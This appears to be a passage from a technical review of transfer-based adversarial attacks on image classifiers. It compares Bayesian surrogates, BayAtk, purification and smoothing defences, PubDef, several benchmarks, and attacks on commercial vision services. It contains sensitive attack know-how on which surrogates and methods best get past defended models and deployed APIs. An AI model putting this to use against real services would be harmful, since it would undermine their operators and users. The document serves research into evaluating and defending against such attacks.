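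A transferred example can't succeed more often than the best white-box attack with the same budget, because a white-box attacker could have chosen the same perturbation. This limit is close to 100% for an ordinary network, so it hardly matters there, but it is much lower for a robust one. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* ran ten steps of PGD at ε = 4/255 directly on four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers. The attack fooled a ViT-B 42.0% of the time, a Swin-B 32.4%, a ResNet-50 32.2% and a ConvNeXt-B, the most recent of the four, 14.2%. The true limits are probably somewhat higher, because a stronger attack could succeed more often.

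Input purification puts a function $P$ in front of the classifier, so the target computes $f(P(x))$. An attacker who crafts the perturbation without $P$ loses whatever part of it $P$ removes. JPEG compression, for example, discards fine detail. The neural representation purifier (NRP) is a network trained to clean adversarial images, and diffusion purifiers add noise and then remove it with an image-generating network. Purifiers can work without restoring the original image. *Shared Vulnerabilities* found that they mostly weaken or redirect the perturbation instead of reversing it.

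Randomized smoothing adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the image and outputs the most common label:

$$F(x) = \arg\max_c\; \Pr_{\eta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[f(x+\eta)=c\big]$$

A perturbation has to change the label on enough noisy copies to change the vote. If it only moves the image into a small misclassified region like the one in VGG-16, the noise will usually move the image back out.

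Smoothing also comes with a guarantee. Suppose $f$ gives the winning label to a share $p_A$ of the noisy copies and any other label to at most $p_B$. Then no perturbation changes the vote if its Euclidean length is below

$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, $p_A$ = 0.9 and $p_B$ = 0.1, the guarantee holds up to a length of 0.64. A per-pixel budget of 16/255 allows a length of about 24 on a 224-pixel colour image, far beyond that. Only experiments can show how well smoothing works against perturbations this large.

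### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches, often 16 pixels wide, and uses attention to combine information from patches anywhere in the image. A convolutional network instead applies small filters to neighbouring pixels. Li and colleagues tested whether examples crafted on a ResNet-50 at ε = 8/255 transfer to transformers. The table shows success rates in percent for I-FGSM, LGV and their own method, which samples weights from a fine-tuned Gaussian.

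| Target | I-FGSM | LGV | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 4.70 | 11.18 | 21.66 |
| DeiT-B | 5.92 | 20.02 | 43.53 |
| Swin-B | 5.18 | 12.14 | 21.84 |
| BEiT | 3.64 | 11.66 | 29.78 |

Their method raised I-FGSM's success rate four- to eightfold, but it averaged only 29% on these targets, compared with 91% on convolutional networks. BayAtk, which masks parts of the image, was also less successful on these targets. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate and ε = 16/255, Fan and colleagues fooled ViT-B 55.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% for BSR, the strongest rival. BayAtk's success rates on PiT-B, Visformer-S and Swin were 58.2%, 69.3% and 71.2%, well below its 94.0% average on convolutional networks.

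The first-order formula suggests two possible reasons. Attention may make a transformer respond to different patterns in the image, so its gradient aligns poorly with a convolutional network's. Or transformers may have smaller gradients, making them less sensitive to any perturbation. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) offers some support for both. Among normally trained models, ViTs were more resistant to both white-box and transferred attacks, and models of one architecture partly resisted examples crafted on another. These results don't show which reason matters more.

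The difference between attention and convolution can't fully explain why vision transformers resist adversarial examples from a ResNet-50, because ConvNeXt, a convolutional network whose design borrows from transformers, resists them about as well. In *Shared Vulnerabilities*, PGD examples from an ordinary ResNet-50 at ε = 4/255 fooled ConvNeXt-B 3.4% of the time, Swin-B 3.6% and ViT-B 1.4%.

ConvNeXt is also a good surrogate for attacking transformers. At ε = 16/255, an input-transformation attack called OPS fooled ViT-B 92.8% of the time with examples made on ConvNeXt-B and 65.0% with examples made on ResNet-50. Transformers may therefore mainly resist examples from older convolutional networks. Newer convolutional networks and transformers share training methods, which could explain some of the gap.

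Across four surrogates, BayAtk beat BSR by 10.0 to 13.2 points on ViT-B and by 1.7 to 6.5 points on the other three transformers. The larger lead on ViT-B may come from BayAtk's masks, which use a 14×14 grid. The most common version of ViT-B divides a 224-pixel image into 14×14 patches, so masking one cell may resemble removing one of the target's patches. Fan and colleagues report results for other grid sizes only on convolutional targets, so this explanation remains untested.

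### BayAtk against older defences

The adversarially trained models in BayAtk's trials use ensemble adversarial training, a 2017 method in which a network trains partly on adversarial examples crafted on other networks, usually with a single gradient step. This takes much less computation than finding the worst perturbation for every training image, but it gives weaker protection. The table shows success rates in percent at ε = 16/255 on two defended versions of Inception-v3 and one of Inception-ResNet-v2.

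| Surrogate | Attack | Inception-v3, version A | Inception-v3, version B | Inception-ResNet-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | BSR | 51.0 | 46.6 | 29.1 |
| Inception-v3 | BayAtk | 55.6 | 52.2 | 32.5 |
| ResNet-152 | BSR | 78.7 | 74.7 | 51.6 |
| ResNet-152 | BayAtk | 82.3 | 77.8 | 55.1 |

Switching from BSR to BayAtk added 3 to 6 points, while switching the surrogate from Inception-v3 to ResNet-152 added 23 to 28. The Inception-v3 surrogate had no advantage even against the two defended Inception-v3 models, which share its architecture.

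Fan and colleagues also tested six defences that transform the input or add noise to it. Using adversarial examples generated on Inception-v3, BayAtk succeeded 40.8% of the time against NRP, compared with 35.5% for BSR. Its success rates were 51.4% against randomized smoothing, 58.4% against JPEG compression, and 50% to 54% against the other three defences.

With Inception-ResNet-v2 as the surrogate, BayAtk's success rates rose to 70.8% against NRP and to between 85.8% and 97.2% against the other defences. Some of these rates match those on undefended networks. But Fan and colleagues don't name the classifier behind each defence. If it was often an Inception-ResNet-v2, the attacker already had a model close to the target, and the high rates show that the defences fail against a nearly white-box attack.

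### Adversarially trained models at a smaller budget

Li and colleagues attacked four models that they describe as robust, again using adversarial examples generated on an ordinary ResNet-50 at ε = 8/255. Success rates are in percent.

| Target | I-FGSM | LGV | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Inception v3 | 11.94 | 18.00 | 25.89 |
| Robust EfficientNet-B0 | 9.48 | 39.06 | 67.05 |
| Robust ResNet-50 | 9.26 | 10.56 | 11.02 |
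| Robust DeiT-S | 10.68 | 11.50 | 12.02 |

The models labeled "robust" were trained in very different ways. One method Li and colleagues cite for them uses adversarial examples to improve accuracy on ordinary images. The EfficientNet probably comes from that work, which would explain why attacks fooled it so easily. The ResNet-50 and DeiT-S come from a 2021 comparison of how well transformers and convolutional networks resist attack. On these two models, the Bayesian surrogate raised I-FGSM's success rate by less than 2 percentage points.

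Even the 9% to 12% may mostly be mistakes the robust models would make without an attack. Li and colleagues selected images that their convolutional targets classified correctly, but they don't report the robust models' error rate on those images before the attack. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images. In *PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023), one adversarially trained ImageNet model misclassified 37% of them, compared with about 20% for an undefended model. The error rate should be lower on images that many other networks classify correctly, but 9% is still plausible.

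If the robust ResNet-50 misclassifies a share $c$ of the images before the attack, and the attack fools a share $s$ of the rest, the measured rate is $c+(1-c)s$. *Shared Vulnerabilities* excluded these clean errors and found that PGD examples from an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled a robust one only 0.4% of the time. If I-FGSM did the same here, its measured rate of 9.26% would put $c$ at 8.9%, and the 11.02% for Li and colleagues' method would mean that it fooled 2.3% of the correctly classified images. This is only an illustration, because the 0.4% comes from a different robust model and half the perturbation budget. But the measured rates are nearly constant across attacks of very different strength, which also suggests that clean errors account for most of the total.

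The same problem affects the transformer results, where I-FGSM's rates of 4% to 6% may include some ordinary errors. This matters less for the Bayesian method because its rates on transformers are much higher.

BayAtk's success on defended models is consistent with these results. Its budget was twice as large, and its adversarially trained targets had learned to resist weaker attacks. The two papers also used different surrogates and images. Li and colleagues ran one defence test at the larger budget of 16/255, against a ResNet-50 with randomized smoothing. Their method succeeded 29.25% of the time, compared with 17.64% for LGV and 9.74% for I-FGSM. Its gain over the other attacks was much larger against smoothing than against adversarial training, although the larger budget probably contributed.

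*RobustBlack* (Djilani and Ghamizi, 2024) supports the distinction between old and strong defences with a broader comparison. It tested 13 black-box attacks on eight ImageNet defences, and the most advanced attacks struggled even against simple adversarially trained models. Models built to withstand strong white-box attacks also resisted black-box attacks better. Success depended on how well the surrogate's robustness matched the target's, which suggests that an ordinary ResNet-50 is a poor surrogate for attacking robust models.

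### Weaknesses that robust models share

*Universal Adversarial Training* (2018) had reported a similar result on CIFAR-10. Its strongest transferred examples came from a robust surrogate and lowered the accuracy of both ordinary models and other robust ones.

In July 2026, *Shared Vulnerabilities* reported a similar pattern on ImageNet, using a small budget and only images that every tested model classified correctly. The table shows how often PGD examples from different surrogates fooled the same robust ResNet-50 at ε = 4/255.

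| Surrogate | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 0.4 |
| Robust ConvNeXt-B | 6.8 |
| Robust Swin-B | 7.0 |
| Robust ViT-B | 7.4 |

The target is the same in every row, so the size of its gradient can't explain the difference. The robust surrogates must have provided better directions, even though none of them shares the target's architecture. With 500 test images, 0.4% is two images and 7% is 35, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

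To look for a cause, the researchers reduced each model's input gradient to a map that marks the gradient at each pixel value as positive, negative or too small to matter. The cosine between two models' maps was near zero when at least one model was ordinary and consistently positive when both were robust. The robust models' maps also concentrated on meaningful parts of the image, such as the main object. Adversarial training seems to make different networks sensitive to some of the same pixels.

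The robust models do share a weakness, but it exposes only a small fraction of images. Across all 12 pairs of these models, PGD examples transferred an average of 5.8% of the time, while white-box PGD on the same models averaged 30.2%. The paper's subtitle, "One Breach Exposes the Family", is therefore too strong for the classifiers. OPS, which improves transfer between ordinary models, averaged 5.9%, essentially no better than PGD.

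Given these results, a Bayesian attacker who thinks the target may be adversarially trained should change the prior to include robust networks among the surrogates. Adding Gaussian noise to an ordinary ResNet-50's weights produces networks similar to other ordinarily trained ones, and none of them is likely to resemble a strongly defended target. Li and colleagues' trials on robust models didn't test robust surrogates, because they used an ordinary ResNet-50 with further training as the surrogate.

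### Attacking through a stand-in purifier

Purifiers shared weaknesses much more widely. *Shared Vulnerabilities* placed eight purifiers in front of an ordinary ResNet-50 and attacked it at ε = 4/255. PGD attacks computed without the purifier succeeded 5.0% to 32.8% of the time. Some of these successes were ordinary errors, because the purifiers made the classifier less accurate. With the diffusion purifier DiffPure, for example, the classifier got 4.8% of unattacked images wrong, and PGD raised this only to 6.0%.

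The researchers then optimised the perturbation through a surrogate purifier $P_S$, a fast diffusion purifier called DDIM. Because it is random, they averaged the loss over $K = 5$ runs:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} J\big(\theta,\, P_S(x+\delta;\,\omega_k),\, y\big)$$

$\omega_k$ is the purifier's random choices in run $k$. Input-augmentation attacks use the same kind of average, but with a resized or masked image in place of the purifier's output. The resulting examples succeeded between 58.0% and 96.2% of the time against the eight purifiers, with an average of 79.5%. The paper's average of 80.4% also includes the undefended classifier.

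The choice of surrogate purifier matters as much as the choice of surrogate network does elsewhere. Examples optimised through DDIM got past DiffPure 63.6% of the time, compared with 7.4% for those optimised through a simple averaging filter. The averaging filter lets through details that DiffPure removes, so an attack that relies on those details fails.

The attacker had the exact ResNet-50 that classified every purifier's output, so these rates don't measure transfer between classifiers. The researchers kept the classifier fixed to isolate the effect of the purifier. A black-box attacker would usually have to guess the classifier too, and would probably succeed less often.

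### Training against public models

Adversarial training is meant to defend against an attacker who knows the target's weights. Sitawarin and colleagues designed PubDef for a weaker attacker, who crafts examples on public models. This attacker can't train or fine-tune a network or send the target a long series of queries.

They treat the contest as a game. The attacker chooses one of $s$ public models and one of $a$ attack algorithms, which gives $s \cdot a$ possible strategies. The defender trains a single model on clean images and on examples from these strategies:

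$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[J(\theta,x,y)+\sum_{i=1}^{s\cdot a}\pi_i\, J(\theta,\, x_i^{adv},\, y)\Big]$$

The weight $\pi_i$ is the probability that the attacker uses strategy $i$. It works like a prior for the defender, who is uncertain about the attacker's surrogate just as the attacker is uncertain about the target. The examples come from public models and don't depend on θ, unlike the worst-case perturbations in ordinary adversarial training, which change whenever θ does.

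One model trained against all the surrogates works better than several specialised ones, as a small example with four public models as surrogates and PGD as the only attack shows. If the defender trained one network against each surrogate and chose between the four at random, and both sides played their best strategies, the defender would classify 73.0% of the attacked images correctly. A single network trained equally on attacks from all four surrogates scored between 90.4% and 96.3%, depending on the surrogate.

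Training on every public model would take too much computation, so Sitawarin and colleagues picked a few different ones. For ImageNet, they chose one ordinary model, one adversarially trained model and one trained to resist image corruption such as noise or blur. How a public model had been trained mattered more than its architecture, which fits the later finding that robust models of different designs share weaknesses.

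They tested the defence with 24 public models and 11 attack algorithms on each dataset. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the columns for attacked images use whichever combination of surrogate and algorithm lowered accuracy the most.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3 | 0.0 | 80.4 | 0.0 |
| Best adversarially trained model of the same architecture | 85.3 | 68.8 | 63.0 | 36.2 |
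| TRS ensemble with adversarial training | 86.9 | 66.7 | not tested | not tested |
| PubDef | 96.1 | 88.6 | 78.6 | 63.0 |

PubDef reduced clean accuracy on ImageNet by less than 2 points, while adversarial training reduced it by 17. (The paper's text gives PubDef's accuracy under attack as 62.3% instead of 63.0%.) The TRS ensemble, whose members are trained to be smooth and to have different gradients, was slightly less accurate under attack on CIFAR-10 than the single adversarially trained model. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, its accuracy under attack was 39.1%, compared with 32.8% for the adversarially trained model and 50.8% for PubDef.

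The ban on training and fine-tuning excludes cSGLD, LGV and the full method of Li and colleagues, which are the strongest attacks that put a distribution on the surrogate's weights. Sitawarin and colleagues justify the ban by arguing that attackers may lack suitable training data, or may find that training costs more than the attack is worth. This argument is more plausible for a private malware detector than for an ImageNet classifier, whose training data are public. BayAtk and adding Gaussian noise to a downloaded network's weights are still allowed, because neither needs training.

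## Independent benchmarks and audits of the comparisons

BayAtk's 94.0% cannot be compared directly with the 91.33% that Li and colleagues reached with a fine-tuned Bayesian surrogate, because the two trials differ in almost every setting.

| Setting | BayAtk | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation budget | 16/255 | 8/255 |
| Steps | 10 | 50 |
| Test images | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Surrogate | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 |
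| Targets in the average | 5 convolutional networks | 10 convolutional networks |

Neither paper tests the other's attack. The larger budget favours BayAtk, but nobody can correct for it afterwards because its effect depends on the attack and the target. Ranking the attacks requires running both under the same conditions.

### A common protocol for a hundred attacks

Wang and colleagues did this for more than a hundred attacks in February 2026. They used 1,000 images, ε = 16/255 and ten steps for untargeted attacks, usually with a ResNet-50 as the surrogate. They tested each attack on 13 models: the ResNet-50 itself, three other convolutional networks, four vision transformers and five defences. The table gives success rates in percent for some of the attacks. DRA fine-tunes the surrogate so that its gradients better reflect the distribution of the data, and OPS combines image transformations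 with random perturbations.

| Attack | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin | Average over 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI (momentum) | 37.4 | 14.5 | 28.1 | 38.3 |
| MaskBlock | 41.9 | 17.0 | 34.5 | 41.8 |
| LGV | 80.6 | 28.0 | 55.9 | 58.8 |
| ANDA | 72.4 | 41.4 | 66.8 | 62.4 |
| BSR | 90.8 | 54.3 | 84.7 | 74.0 |
| Bayesian surrogate | 96.5 | 53.7 | 82.1 | 74.1 |
| DRA | 95.0 | 75.3 | 86.4 | 86.4 |
| OPS | 98.7 | 90.6 | 96.3 | 91.2 |

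BayAtk seems to be missing from this benchmark. For the MaskBlock row, Wang and colleagues cite the 2025 paper that introduced BayAtk, but they describe an attack that blanks out whole blocks of the image in turn. That description matches the 2022 version, whereas BayAtk randomly scales small cells. The row's 3.5-point gain over momentum also fits the 0.3 to 3.6 points that Fan and colleagues reported when they added MaskBlock to other attacks. The evidence for BayAtk's claimed lead over BSR therefore still comes from its own paper.

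The Bayesian surrogate had the highest average of the eight ensemble attacks in the benchmark, and the averages probably understate its lead. According to the caption, every ensemble attack used ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3 as surrogates. But LGV fooled Inception-v3 only 80.6% of the time, while a plain ensemble of the four networks fooled it 99.5% of the time, as expected in a white-box attack. LGV and the Bayesian surrogate were probably built from the ResNet-50 alone. If so, the plain ensemble's average of 66.8% includes four white-box results, compared with one in the Bayesian surrogate's average. On the four transformers, which no attack used as surrogates, the Bayesian surrogate averaged 71% and the plain ensemble 54%.

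Wang and colleagues credit this result to sampling from a posterior. Their benchmark can't establish that, because it doesn't include a run with the same fine-tuning but without sampling. Two attacks that tune the surrogate's weights without a posterior did as well or better. DRA averaged 86.4%, and AWT, which adjusts the weights during the attack to make the loss flatter and smoother, averaged 74.4%.

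A ranking of untargeted attacks may not hold for targeted ones, where the attacker wants a particular wrong label. The Bayesian surrogate and BSR are practically tied for untargeted attacks, but in targeted attacks with 300 steps at the same budget, the Bayesian surrogate averaged 40.5% and BSR 23.6%. On VGG-16, the rates were 85.3% and 27.2%. L2T, an attack that learns which combination of image transformations to apply at each step, averaged 56.6%.

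The benchmark also lets us compare the Bayesian surrogate with its own earlier results. At ε = 8/255 and 50 steps, Li and colleagues fooled Inception v3 73.12% of the time and ViT-B 21.66% of the time. At ε = 16/255 and ten steps, Wang and colleagues fooled them 96.5% and 53.7% of the time. These increases are far bigger than the 3-point gap between the two headline figures. The larger ε probably accounts for most of the increase, though the images and possibly the model versions also differ.

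Many published improvements disappeared under the common protocol. The momentum attack VMI-FGSM, from 2021, scored 52.7%, and ten of the 21 gradient-based attacks that the benchmark lists after it scored less. Wang and colleagues blame unfair comparisons, since a new attack can look strong if its inventors compare it only with weak or outdated ones.

The benchmark's formula counts every wrong label as a success, even if the model would have mislabeled the image without an attack. This makes weak attacks look stronger on defended models than they are. The 27 gradient-based attacks fooled ordinary VGG-16 between 36.5% and 95.3% of the time, but all of them scored between 39.7% and 49.7% on the adversarially trained model, which probably mislabels nearly 40% of the images without any attack. Counting those mistakes adds about 3 points to every average but doesn't change the order of the attacks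 much.

### TA-Bench and one gradient per step

Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, introduced an earlier benchmark called TA-Bench. They are the same four researchers who proposed the Bayesian surrogate, and TA-Bench includes that attack along with LGV and about 30 others. It isn't an independent check on their own method, but it is useful on other questions. (*TAA-Bench*, a smaller framework with a confusingly similar name, comes from *Benchmarking Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2024) and reproduces ten attacks.)

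TA-Bench uses ε = 8/255, 100 steps and 5,000 images that all of its targets classify correctly. It tests attacks with ten different surrogates, including four transformers and an MLP-Mixer, which uses neither convolution nor attention. Varying the surrogate matters because an attack may work well only with ResNet-50, the surrogate that most papers use.

The targets also process each image as they would in normal use. A ResNet-50, for example, usually resizes and crops an image before classifying it. Many earlier tests skipped these steps. For I-FGSM on a ResNet-50, including them lowered the average success rate from 13.84% to 12.21%, which removed about an eighth of the successes.

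The choice of targets had a larger effect. With plain I-FGSM, a ResNet-50 surrogate and ε = 8/255, the same four researchers reported average success rates of 27.69% in their first Bayesian paper, 20.47% in the second and 12.21% here. The number of steps and the preprocessing also changed between the first and last papers, but the main difference is probably that the later target sets contain more transformers and modern convolutional networks.

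TA-Bench comes closest to equalising computation when it compares ways of altering the image. SIM and Admix normally average the gradients from several altered copies at each step, so some of their published advantage may come from the extra gradients. TA-Bench allowed every method one altered copy per step, for a total of 100 gradients per image. It then tested many combinations of methods with each of the ten surrogates.

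The best combination fooled the other networks 57.58% of the time on average. It adds uniform noise, drops random patches of the perturbation, resizes and shifts the image, and uses a form of momentum. Replacing this momentum with either of two other kinds changed the result by at most 0.04 percentage points, so the new kinds of momentum that papers present as advances may make little difference.

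Adding SIM or Admix slightly lowered the best combination's success rate, to 56.88% with SIM and 55.89% with Admix, which includes SIM. Both had helped when their inventors tested them against simpler attacks. Dropping patches may already provide the same benefit. Patch dropping also resembles the masking in BayAtk, so BayAtk's advantage might shrink if its rivals dropped patches too, or if it used one copy per step instead of 20. TA-Bench doesn't include BayAtk, which appeared later.

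### Does a large budget only damage the image?

Wang et al. and Fan et al. both used ε = 16/255, the usual budget for untargeted attacks. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* argues that success at this budget may be weak evidence of transfer. A perturbation that large can spoil the parts of the image that any classifier needs. Many models would then make mistakes even if their gradients had nothing in common.

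To test this, the researchers crafted examples from 500 images using an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate, then tried them on ordinary ConvNeXt-B, ViT-B and Swin-B networks. The table shows average success rates in percent. BFA and P2FA disrupt the surrogate's internal features, MEF searches for flat regions of the loss, and FAP trains a network to generate perturbations.

| Attack | Untargeted, 16/255 | Untargeted, 4/255 | Targeted, 16/255 |
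|---|---|---|---|
| OPS | 71.9 | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| BFA | 51.4 | 6.9 | 0.6 |
| AWT | 50.2 | 8.1 | 0.0 |
| MEF | 49.4 | 8.6 | 1.6 |
| P2FA | 30.2 | 5.5 | 0.7 |
| FAP | 17.1 | 5.7 | 0.1 |
| PGD | 6.2 | 2.8 | 0.0 |

At the smaller budget, OPS is still first and PGD last, but BFA falls from second to fourth and MEF rises from fourth to second. The gaps also become small. With 1,500 attempts per attack, the 1.7-point gap between MEF and BFA is about 25 images, and the 0.2-point gap between FAP and P2FA is three.

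The researchers then replaced the surrogate with an adversarially trained Swin-B. With this surrogate, plain PGD at 16/255 fooled four ordinary networks 78.5% of the time on average, a higher rate than OPS had achieved with the ResNet-50. They conclude that a high success rate at this budget can result from the protocol and the choice of surrogate rather than the quality of the attack.

This conclusion is well supported, but the evidence for image damage is weaker. Under the first-order formula, an attack at 4/255 can overcome only a quarter of the margin that one at 16/255 can, so success rates would be lower at 4/255 even if every success came from a direction that the two models share.

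The result with the robust Swin-B also has two possible explanations. Its perturbations may wipe out recognisable parts of the object, which the researchers would count as damage, or they may disrupt features that all the networks use, as Springer and colleagues proposed for slightly robust surrogates. These explanations overlap because the features robust networks use tend to lie on the main object.

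In the table, PGD from the ordinary ResNet-50 fooled the three targets only 6.2% of the time with the same budget as the other attacks, which counts against the simplest version of the objection. A change of up to 16 brightness steps therefore doesn't break these networks by itself, and any damage must depend on the pattern of the perturbation. Older networks may be more fragile, since those that Liu and colleagues tested made many mistakes under somewhat larger random noise. The researchers' tests of the protocol don't include a run with random noise at 16/255, which would have given a baseline for each target.

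Targeted attacks give a better test, because general damage to an image is unlikely to produce the one label the attacker chose. Here the researchers found almost no transfer. But they allowed only ten steps, and several attacks failed even on their own surrogate. AWT produced the chosen label on the ResNet-50 just 13.6% of the time, and BFA 27.0%. For these two, the low success rates on other networks may only mean that ten steps were too few.

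With 300 steps at the same budget, Wang and colleagues got much higher targeted success rates from a ResNet-50. L2T made a ViT output the attacker's label 41.5% of the time and a Swin 84.3%. Damage alone can't explain these rates, so some attacks at 16/255 clearly exploit something the models have in common, though damage could still be the cause of many untargeted successes.

The objection applies less to the Bayesian surrogate than to BayAtk. Li and colleagues had already reported an average of 80% for the Bayesian surrogate on five ImageNet networks at 4/255, where image damage is an unlikely cause, while Fan and colleagues' main trials of BayAtk were all at 16/255. *Shared Vulnerabilities* leaves the Bayesian surrogate out of its tests because it counts as an ensemble, and the rules allow only a single surrogate. Part of the gap between the 80% and the 14.3% for OPS in *Shared Vulnerabilities*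 probably comes from the latter's targets, which were two transformers and a ConvNeXt instead of older convolutional networks.

Success rates from different studies may not be comparable even when the attack budget is the same. Wang and colleagues and *Shared Vulnerabilities* ran five of the same attacks with the same code library, at 16/255 with ten steps on a ResNet-50. The success rates on a ViT were 21 to 35 points lower in *Shared Vulnerabilities*. OPS, for example, scored 65.0% there and 90.6% in Wang and colleagues' tests. The step sizes differed, and *Shared Vulnerabilities* kept only images that every model classified correctly, which are probably harder to attack. The order of the five attacks was almost the same in both studies; only MEF and AWT swapped places. The ranking from a single protocol therefore seems more reliable than its success rates.

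### What the attacker already knows

All of these benchmarks let the attacker use surrogates trained on the same images as the target. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, object that a real outsider would have neither the target's training data nor its list of labels. In nearly all of the 18 earlier attacks they list, the surrogate and the target shared both the training data and the labels.

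To measure how much this helps, they collected about two million pictures from services such as Flickr and Google and trained their own surrogates on a small part of them. These surrogates distinguished 2, 14 or 24 classes (the last is given as 25 in their text) instead of ImageNet's 1,000. They then trained a generator to produce universal perturbations, each of which has to work on many images. They added the perturbations to pictures from six classes, including tanks, gorillas and koalas, and recorded how far the accuracy of three ImageNet networks fell. The table gives the fall in percentage points.

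| Surrogates | Target's data and labels available | Withheld, 24 classes | Withheld, 14 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18 | 57.80 | 53.89 | 40.33 |
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, VGG-11, VGG-16 | 67.50 | 57.13 | 54.71 |
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18, ResNet-34 | 71.93 | 58.11 | 61.02 |

Withholding the data and labels made the attack 4 to 14 points less effective with 24-class surrogates and 11 to 17 points less effective with 14-class ones. With three two-class surrogates, accuracy fell by 33.63 points, 24 fewer than with full knowledge. In the better cases, the attack kept most of its effect, so it can work without shared data, though tests that share data overstate the threat.

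The new surrogates were trained on only a few classes, with about 1,000 images per class, so they had far less training data than an ImageNet network. Some of the loss may therefore come from weaker surrogates rather than from different data. The attacker still knew something about the target, because all six attacked classes are ImageNet categories.

The results are noisy as well. When Jalwana and colleagues reversed the roles and attacked their own 24-class networks from ImageNet surrogates, accuracy fell by 27.31 to 59.25 points, depending on which three or four surrogates they used. A 4-point gap in the main comparison may therefore mean very little.

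This audit did not test the Bayesian attacks, but some of them depend more than others on the attacker having the target's training data. cSGLD, LGV and the fine-tuned Gaussian all train on ImageNet, and the argument for a posterior $p(\theta \mid D)$ assumes that $D$ is the target's own training set. An attacker with different data would sample from $p(\theta \mid D')$, and those networks might resemble one another more than they resemble the target. TA-Bench states openly that its attacker has the training data and nothing else. BayAtk needs only a downloaded network, though in its published trials that network shared the target's data and labels.

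### Counting the cost

Every untargeted attack in Wang and colleagues' benchmark nominally takes ten steps, but some attacks need more computation per step. An attack that uses only momentum computes one gradient per step, while many others average gradients over several altered images. Wang and colleagues recommend that future papers report this computation, but their own tables don't adjust for it, so part of the ranking may reflect how many gradients each attack computes.

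Fine-tuning is harder to account for because the attacker does it only once, however many images they attack. ImageNet has about 1.3 million training images, so ten epochs with two gradients per update, as in Li and colleagues' method, take roughly 26 million gradients. That is 5,200 per image for 5,000 test images, compared with 200 for BayAtk, but only 26 per image for a million. Leaving aside the gradients needed to attack the fine-tuned surrogate, the two methods use the same number of gradients at about 130,000 images. The choice between them could therefore reasonably depend on how many adversarial examples the attacker wants.

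A fair comparison between BayAtk and the Bayesian surrogate would need to hold the following fixed:

- **Budget and goal:** the same ε, tested at a small and a large value, for both untargeted and targeted attacks, with random noise of the same size as a baseline.
- **Models:** the same surrogate and target weights, not just the same architectures. Wang and colleagues warn that newer downloadable versions of ResNet are more robust than the old ones.
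- **Images:** the same photographs, all correctly classified by every target before the attack, with white-box results left out of the average.
- **Processing:** each target's usual resizing and cropping, and adversarial examples saved as ordinary image files. An attack computes fractional pixel values, and saving rounds them off.
- **Knowledge:** the same access to training data and labels, and no tuning of the attack on the networks that will serve as targets.
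- **Gradients per image:** the total over all steps, altered copies and sampled networks, with enough steps for each attack to succeed on its own surrogate.
- **Preparation:** the cost of any fine-tuning, along with the number of images over which the attacker spreads it.

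## Tests on deployed services and vision-language models

Researchers can hold all of these settings fixed in a laboratory because they own the target, but the operator of a commercial service controls most of them. A live test, unlike a benchmark on public networks, can therefore show whether an attack works when the attacker doesn't know the target's training data, architecture or defences.

Results from deployed services are hard to explain. The service may resize, crop or compress an image before classifying it. If an attack fails, outsiders can't tell whether the gradients were poorly aligned or compression removed the perturbation. The operator may also replace the model without notice, so two attacks tested a month apart may have been run against different models. Many of these tests use 100 images or fewer.

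It can be unclear whether an attack on a deployed service succeeded. An ImageNet network picks one of 1,000 labels, while a service returns several labels from its own list, each with a confidence score. For a picture of a baseball, Amazon's Rekognition returned "Sports" at 91.7%, "Sphere" at 86.7% and "Baseball" at 78.9%. This would be an error if only the top label counted.

### Four commercial services in 2022

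The baseball example comes from *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, a study by Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) of services from Google, Amazon, Baidu and Alibaba. They tested 180 combinations of surrogate, training method and attack on the same 200 photographs from ten ImageNet classes, producing 36,000 adversarial examples. They ran a second set of the same size on classifying faces as male or female, a task Google's service didn't offer.

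For each class and service, the researchers listed acceptable labels based on the service's responses to unaltered images. They ignored labels with confidence below 50% for Google and Amazon and below 10% for Baidu and Alibaba. An attack succeeded if no acceptable label remained in the service's response. They separately counted how often the service returned the surrogate's wrong label, even if it also returned an acceptable one.

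The table gives both rates in percent, averaged over all the attacks on ResNet surrogates. The last column is a test with near-random noise.

| Service | No acceptable label | Surrogate's wrong label returned | No acceptable label, noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2 | 10.0 | 39.1 |
| Baidu | 19.3 | 2.9 | 36.7 |
| Amazon | 7.1 | 3.8 | 16.5 |
| Alibaba | 6.4 | 9.7 | 25.4 |

For the noise test, Mao and colleagues randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by the full budget of 0.1, or about 26 brightness steps. They tried up to 1,000 random patterns per image and stopped if one fooled the surrogate. The method used no gradients, yet it beat the average attack on all four services.

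Several attacks in that average make much smaller changes, so FGSM, which also changes every value by the full budget, is a fairer comparison. Adding up the effects in the study's regression gives FGSM from a ResNet an estimated success rate of about 30% on Google and 14% on Amazon, both lower than the noise's. With a VGG-16 surrogate, the estimates rise to 45% and 29%. A good surrogate seems to help, but much of the success at this budget probably comes from damage to the image. Mao and colleagues concede that some of the noise is visible.

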